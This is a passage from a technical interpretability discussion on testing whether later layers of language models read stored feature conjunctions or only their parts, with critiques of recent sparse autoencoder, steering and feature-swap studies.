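The addition edit, h′ = h + w⊥, is applied to the activation for a blue circle or a red square. Neither edit changes the activation's components along u and v. Setting the component along n to zero would be simpler, but if h₀ has a nonzero component along n, this would produce an activation unlike that of any of the four objects.

The estimate of w comes from four averages, and the noise in all four adds up. Suppose the activations for each kind of object scatter around their average with total variance σ², summed over all dimensions, and the researcher averages m inputs of each kind. The noise in w then has an expected squared length of 4σ²/m. If σ² is 25 times the squared length of the true remainder, 100 inputs of each kind give noise about as long as the remainder, and the cosine between the estimated and true directions is only about 0.71. With 1,000 inputs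 of each kind, the cosine is about 0.95. Estimating w⊥ on one set of inputs and running the edits on another also helps, because chance patterns in the first set then can't produce the effect.

The simplest control adds or subtracts a random vector of the same length, also perpendicular to u and v. As in the test on weights, a stricter control uses the remainders of unrelated combinations, scaled to the same length. Answers that depend on colour alone or shape alone should not change. If they do, the edit has disturbed more than the conjunction. The word forms and grammatical classes that Houghton and colleagues studied would be a good first case, because most of their interaction lay outside the span of the parts.

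Normalization can still make two edits of equal length affect the network differently. Suppose h₀, u, v and w are perpendicular vectors of length 1, so that a blue square's activation has length 2. Removing w shortens the activation to about 1.73, and normalization then makes everything else about 15 percent larger. Subtracting a random perpendicular vector of length 1 lengthens the activation to about 2.24, and normalization then makes everything else about 11 percent smaller. The control therefore changes the blue and square components that later layers read in the opposite direction from the edit. Freezing the normalization factors at their original values avoids this. As before, the problem is smaller when the baseline makes up most of the activation.

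### Unnatural activations and compensating layers

Adding the "blue square" remainder to the activation for a blue circle creates an activation that has the remainder but not the direction for "square". The network never produced this combination in training, so training did not shape how later layers respond to it. A neuron that fires only when the remainder and "circle" occur together would never have fired on natural inputs, and its output could be arbitrary. Such a neuron may change the answer after the edit even if no later layer uses the remainder on ordinary text.

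The removal edit has a milder version of the same problem. To check for it, a researcher can apply the edit gradually, from a small fraction of w⊥ to all of it, and compare the edit's size with the natural variation along n among blue squares. An effect that appears while the activation is still within that range is more credible than one that appears only at full strength. A researcher can also test, without any edit, whether blue squares with a naturally smaller component along n get different answers. That comparison is only correlational, but it uses activations the model produces itself.

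A removal that leaves the output unchanged is also ambiguous. The edit leaves blue and square in the stream, so a later MLP layer can recompute the conjunction for the rest of the network. The output may then stay the same even if a neuron in the next layer reads w⊥. Recording the inputs of the next layer's neurons, as well as the final output, would reveal this. The researcher could also isolate one reader's contribution by holding the other components at their original values while that reader processes the edited input. Kamath and colleagues suspected this kind of compensation when they had to edit many attention heads to change an answer.

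### Removing a unit and removing a direction

If many units carry the same feature, removing one will have almost no effect. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, showed this in a language model with 125 million parameters, built with some units that have an explicit logical form. In each MLP layer, a quarter of the parameters went to pairs of conditions p and q, each a number between 0 and 1. Each pair produced two outputs, p·q for "p and q" and p·(1 − q) for "p and not q". The rest of the layer consisted of ordinary neurons.

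One readable unit in the first layer separated frequent function words and punctuation from content words such as "Nintendo". Removing its output, or flipping its second condition, changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. Oskin then removed the corresponding direction from the layer's whole output, which deletes the feature from every unit that writes it. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal length. For a unit that marked sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Oskin concluded that experiments on redundant networks should remove directions, because removing single units understates a feature's importance.

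The size of these ratios is harder to interpret, because the two edits may have removed very different amounts of the activation. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/768 of an activation's squared length, so a direction that carried a fifth would carry about 150 times as much. The damage was also only moderately specific. It was 1.6 times as large on function words for the first feature and 4.2 times as large in the relevant positions for the second. Removing the unit had almost no effect, however, so the contrast between unit and direction doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

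Because w⊥ is a direction, editing it removes the conjunction from every unit that writes it at that layer and position, but copies may remain elsewhere. In Oskin's model, removing the logical units from any single layer after the first did little damage, but removing them from all layers raised the loss by 5.16 nats. The increases from removing them one layer at a time sum to only about 3.5 nats. Much of this effect is not specific to logical units, since removing an equal number of ordinary neurons from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats. Even so, testing one layer at a time can make a distributed feature look unnecessary.

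A null result from a remainder edit is informative only if the behaviour being tested needs the combination. Every logical unit in the same model could compute a conjunction, but most did not. In the deeper layers q stayed near 0.5, so p·q was roughly half of p. Even in the first layer, the average of p·q fell from 0.195 to 0.087 over two passes through the training text. When Oskin trained the same kind of unit on parity, a task that rewards multiplying inputs, the share of units using both conditions jumped from 0.6 to 47.5 percent just as the network learned to solve it.

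### Keeping and removing subsets of latents

A large set of edits to whole latents comes from *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* by Ma, Mei and Sala, the October 2026 paper that proposed the SAE Additivity Residual. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and token position. Latent *i* contributes the vector δᵢ, its strength times its decoder direction. Keeping a subset S of the 16 and removing the others gives the activation

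h(S) = h − Σ δᵢ, summed over the latents not in S

Everything else in the activation stays fixed, including the SAE's reconstruction error, so keeping all 16 latents returns the original activation. The rest of the model then runs on h(S), and g(S) is a measure of the model's behaviour, usually the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer.

The best additive prediction ĝ(S) is a constant plus a separate effect for each latent in S. The residual compares its errors with the total variation in behaviour:

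SAR₁ = Σ (g(S) − ĝ(S))² / Σ (g(S) − ḡ)²

Both sums run over all 65,536 subsets, and ḡ is the average behaviour. A value of 0.05 means separate effects explain 95 percent of the variance. In practice, Ma, Mei and Sala sampled 384 subsets per prompt, fitted the effects on 256 of them and measured the errors on the other 128.

The residual consists of interactions between latents. For a pair *i* and *j*, with the other latents held fixed, the interaction is

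Δᵢⱼ = g(both) − g(i only) − g(j only) + g(neither)

This is the formula for w applied to behaviour instead of activations. When each latent has a 50% chance of being kept, a pair adds 1/16 of its squared average interaction to the unexplained variance, a triple adds 1/64 of its squared average interaction, and so on. For a reader that outputs 1 when blue and square are both present and 0 otherwise, the pair adds 1/16 and the total variance is 3/16, so the residual is 1/3, as given earlier for reader A.

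The main comparison tested six behaviours in each of three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B), giving 18 settings. The behaviours were copying a name, subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns, factual recall, identifying an indirect object and comparing two numbers. Median residuals ranged from about 0.015 to 0.082, so separate effects explained more than 90 percent of the variance in the typical prompt. As a check, the researchers replaced the behaviour with a linear function of the edited activation, and the residual was zero up to rounding error, as the theory requires.

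Ma, Mei and Sala tested whether the low residuals were specific to the SAE's latents or reflected how the later layers behave in that region of activation space, however it is divided. They rotated the 16 contributions into 16 mixtures with the same total and the same span. The latents had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings, but in some settings the difference was small. For agreement in Mistral-7B, the medians were 0.0218 for the latents and 0.1196 for the mixtures. For number comparison in the same model, they were 0.0646 and 0.0656, and the latents did better than the typical rotation on only 54 percent of prompts.

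The rotation result is evidence that SAE latents are better units than arbitrary mixtures, but it doesn't favour separate latents over composite ones. A composite "blue square" latent could pass the same test, because it would also have a more consistent effect than a random mixture of 16 unrelated latents. Choosing between the two would require testing a dictionary with composite latents and one with separate latents on the same prompts, and counting how many effects each needs.

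Adding an effect for each of the 120 pairs improved the predictions in every setting. Average rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of held-out subsets, rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959. This gain did not come only from having more coefficients, because adding 120 randomly chosen three-way effects instead of the pair effects gave worse results in all 18 settings. The pair effects therefore account for part of what the separate effects miss, although predictions from the separate effects alone already ordered the subsets well.

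Removing only half of each contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, so some of the measured interaction comes from making large deletions. The residual was also usually lower in later layers. For copying in Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. Random mixtures showed the same trend in eight of nine comparisons, which suggests that part of the decline occurs because fewer layers remain to combine the latents.

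Interactions were much larger in a steering experiment that used 16 published directions, spread over layers 12 to 30 of Llama-3.1 8B, and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. An additive model, which includes only each direction's separate effect, left 64 percent of the variance unexplained. Adding pairwise interactions reduced this to 39 percent and raised rank fidelity from 0.5874 to 0.7790. But in five of the 14 subject areas, including law and mathematics, the pairwise model had larger errors than the additive model on held-out combinations. Noise may explain some of this, since the pairwise model has 137 coefficients to fit and there were 100 questions per subject.

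### Interactions between latents and stored conjunctions

Interactions like these show that later layers respond to latents occurring together. They don't show that any layer reads a stored conjunction, and the reason lies in how the experiment edits the activations. For any two latents, with the others held fixed,

h(both) − h(i only) − h(j only) + h(neither) = 0

because each edit removes a fixed vector. The four edited activations are additive by construction, so their own interaction term is exactly zero. Any interaction in the output must have arisen in the later layers, whether from a neuron's threshold, an attention head's products or normalization.

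Even if the network stored a conjunction of the two features, this experiment would not switch it on and off with the pair. The conjunction might have its own latent, which the experiment keeps or removes separately. It might lie in the part of the activation that stays fixed, where it would remain even after both parts were removed. Or the decoder directions of the two latents might each contain a piece of it, which would be kept or removed with that latent.

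For the same reason, a small residual doesn't show that later layers ignore a stored conjunction. If w has its own latent, a neuron that reads only w has a residual of zero, as reader B did earlier. If w belongs to the fixed part of the activation, the neuron's response is constant and adds nothing to the residual. The residual is also a share of the total variance, so a few strong latents can make it small. Suppose a behaviour rises by 1 when blue and square are both present and by 10 when an unrelated third latent is present. The residual is then about 0.0025, although the first effect depends entirely on the pair.

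Running the experiment with u, v and w⊥ as the three contributions would distinguish these cases. Keeping or removing each vector gives eight activations. A reader that computes the conjunction from the parts would show an interaction between u and v and no effect of w⊥. A reader of the stored conjunction would show only an effect of w⊥. A reader that requires both the parts and the conjunction would respond only when all three vectors are present, which also produces a three-way interaction. The off-distribution problem would remain, since most of the eight combinations never occur naturally.

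### Factorial stimuli and "integration features"

The 2 × 2 design that defines w can also guide the choice of prompts. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) used formal and informal prompts, each either emotional or neutral, to argue that networks store both which features are present ("identity") and how they combine ("integration"). If so, the integration information could include conjunctions like those discussed here.

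Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from those latents. The second model had a linear part and a part built from products of pairs of latents. Another SAE, trained on the product part's internal values, produced 7,500 "integration features".

The product of two on/off latents is 1 only when both are active, so a product term that adds a vector to the activation resembles w. But these terms contributed little. The second model reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4 percent, and 95.5 percent of that reduction came from the linear part. In a later version that trained all the pieces together, the linear part alone reduced the error in the model's output probabilities by 50.9 percent, and including the products raised this to 51.9 percent. Even this small contribution may not reflect a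 conjunction that the network stores, because an SAE's thresholds and its limit on active latents affect its error, and products of latents may predict the resulting distortions.

The paper's claim about behaviour is based mainly on integration feature 4022, which responded differently to the four kinds of prompt. Claflin set the feature's activation to several multiples of its usual value and measured changes in the logits of four groups of words: formal and unemotional (such as "perhaps"), formal and emotional ("devastated"), casual and unemotional ("whatever"), and casual and emotional ("totally"). An analysis of variance showed an interaction between formality and emotion (F = 5.06, p = 0.027), which Claflin took as evidence that the two features combine nonlinearly.

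However, formality and emotion in this analysis are properties of the output words, and the researcher did not switch them on and off in the activation. A single fixed direction can produce such an interaction without combining anything. If a direction raises the logits of casual, emotional words like "totally" by 1 and leaves the other three groups unchanged, the four effects are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and their interaction is 1. To test whether formality and emotion combine inside the network, a researcher would need to add each to the activation separately, then add both together, and compare the effects on the same words.

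The statistical evidence is also weak. The interaction had p-values of 0.027, 0.026 and 0.040 at multipliers of −4, 0 and 4, which do not clearly show that the effect grows with the feature's strength. One comparison feature showed no similar effect, and neither did changes to the linear part, but these are few controls for a dictionary of 7,500 features. The integration features activated most strongly on tokens such as "that" and a closing bracket, so it remains unclear what they represent. Training used only the error at layer 16, so it did not favour features that later layers read.

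### Swapping a concept or a relation

Questions about facts often combine a concept with a relation, as in "the capital of China". Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tried to change each part of such questions separately in Gemma 2 2B. They used SAEs at every layer and linked latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across a prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. After discarding latents that fire on more than 1 percent of text, they were left with connected groups, some for a concept such as China and others for a relation such as "capital".

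They then removed the group that matched the prompt and amplified another. For example, when asked about China's language, the model answered "English" after they replaced the China group with the Nigeria group, and "Beijing" after they replaced the language group with the capitals group. The table gives the success rates in percent. The last column is the product of the first two rates, which is the expected rate of both swaps succeeding if they were independent.

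| Task | Swap concept | Swap relation | Swap both | Product of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96 | 93 | 90 | 89 |
| Translations of 11 words | 75 | 98 | 64 | 74 |
| Changes to 8 verbs | 48 | 23 | 19 | 11 |

For country facts, swapping both parts works about as often as we would predict from the success rates of the separate swaps, as we would expect if the model keeps the country and the relation apart and later layers combine whichever two they receive. For translation, the combined swap does somewhat worse. The averages for verbs combine very different results. Swapping both parts succeeded 79 percent of the time when the target was the verb's first letter, but almost never when it was a synonym, an antonym or the past tense.

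Being able to change the concept and the relation separately favours a model in which they enter as separate parts. It is weaker evidence about what later layers read, because the edits would work just as well if the network combined the parts into a stored conjunction and then read that. Most country groups begin in the first layer, so a swap from China to Nigeria takes effect before most of the network has run. Any later direction for "capital of China" would then fail to form, and one for "capital of Nigeria" could form instead. In the addition example, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues left the digits alone and swapped the features that represent their combination.

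Deng and colleagues' method of building the groups also limits what their experiments can show about conjunctions. For countries and translations, they kept only the latents that a concept's groups shared across relations, and only those that a relation's groups shared across concepts. This discards any latent specific to one pair, such as China with "capital". They also chose among candidate country groups partly by whether removing them changed the output compositionally, which favours groups that act like parts. For verbs, groups specific to each pair steered better than shared ones, so the parts seem less independent of each other.

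The amplified latents may also have pushed the model into states it never reaches on normal text. Using a single latent per part still achieved 83 percent for either swap alone and 75 percent for both, so the groups' advantage may come from changing copies of the same information in many layers, much as in Oskin's model. A sharper test would swap China for Nigeria while keeping the latents specific to the combination of "China" and "capital" at their original strength. If the model still answered "Abuja", those latents could not be necessary for the choice of capital. If it returned to "Beijing", later layers would be using something specific to the pair, and splitting those latents into parts and a remainder could show what it is.

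### One latent's effect across many contexts

Removing a latent always changes the activations at its own layer along the same direction, but the effect on the output can vary with context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues measured this variation in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026). They removed single latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each and recorded the change in every token's logit. They compared three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 latents.

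Each removal of the latent gives a vector of logit changes. If the vectors from different contexts point the same way, their average pairwise cosine is close to 1, and the latent acts as a fixed direction in the output. Otherwise, they may still lie along one axis with opposite signs, fall into a few clusters, or occupy a space of a few dimensions. Hoang and colleagues tested for these patterns in order and called the remaining cases diffuse or undefined.

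They separated latents associated with facts, such as which country a city is in, from latents that are active while the model copies a word or applies a rule given in the prompt. Consistent directions were rare in both groups. Among the fact latents with enough data, 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 had a consistent direction, depending on the kind of SAE. Another 14 to 36 percent had effects with some simpler structure, mostly within a few dimensions. Of 239 selections of copying and rule latents, counted separately for each task and SAE, 3 had a consistent direction, 3 had effects in a few dimensions, and almost all the others had diffuse or undefined effects.

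The copying and rule latents still mattered for the answers. In a task that required finding a label defined in the prompt, removing nine of them together reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent. Removing nine other latents with similar activation frequency and strength left average accuracy at 93.6 percent. These controls are stricter than random directions of equal length, because they remove content that the network normally carries. The variable effects also make sense for copying, because the same operation must promote a different word each time.

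If a latent's effect varies across contexts, this shows that later layers combine it with other information, but they could be reading either the conjunction direction or only its parts. For example, removing blue affects reader A's output only when the object is a square. If a neuron instead reads a stored conjunction, the effect of a composite latent that contains the remainder and fires only for blue squares also varies, because the layers after that neuron use its output differently in different sentences.

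Hoang and colleagues compared each latent with itself across contexts, not composite latents with their parts, so their results do not show whether the effect of a composite latent differs from the sum of its parts' effects. Such a difference would not by itself show that anything reads the remainder. For reader A, removing either blue or square from a blue square lowers the output by 1. These two effects sum to 2, but removing the composite latent lowers the output by only 1, so the effects differ even though reader A does not use the stored conjunction.

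Removing both parts at once gives a better comparison. A researcher would split the composite latent's contribution into a piece along the parts' directions and a remainder, then remove the first piece, the remainder and the whole contribution in separate runs. For reader A, removing the first piece has the same effect as removing the whole contribution, and removing the remainder has no effect. For reader B, the remainder accounts for the whole effect. Repeating this across many sentences, with remainders from similarly active latents as controls, would show how often a composite latent's effect depends on more than its parts.
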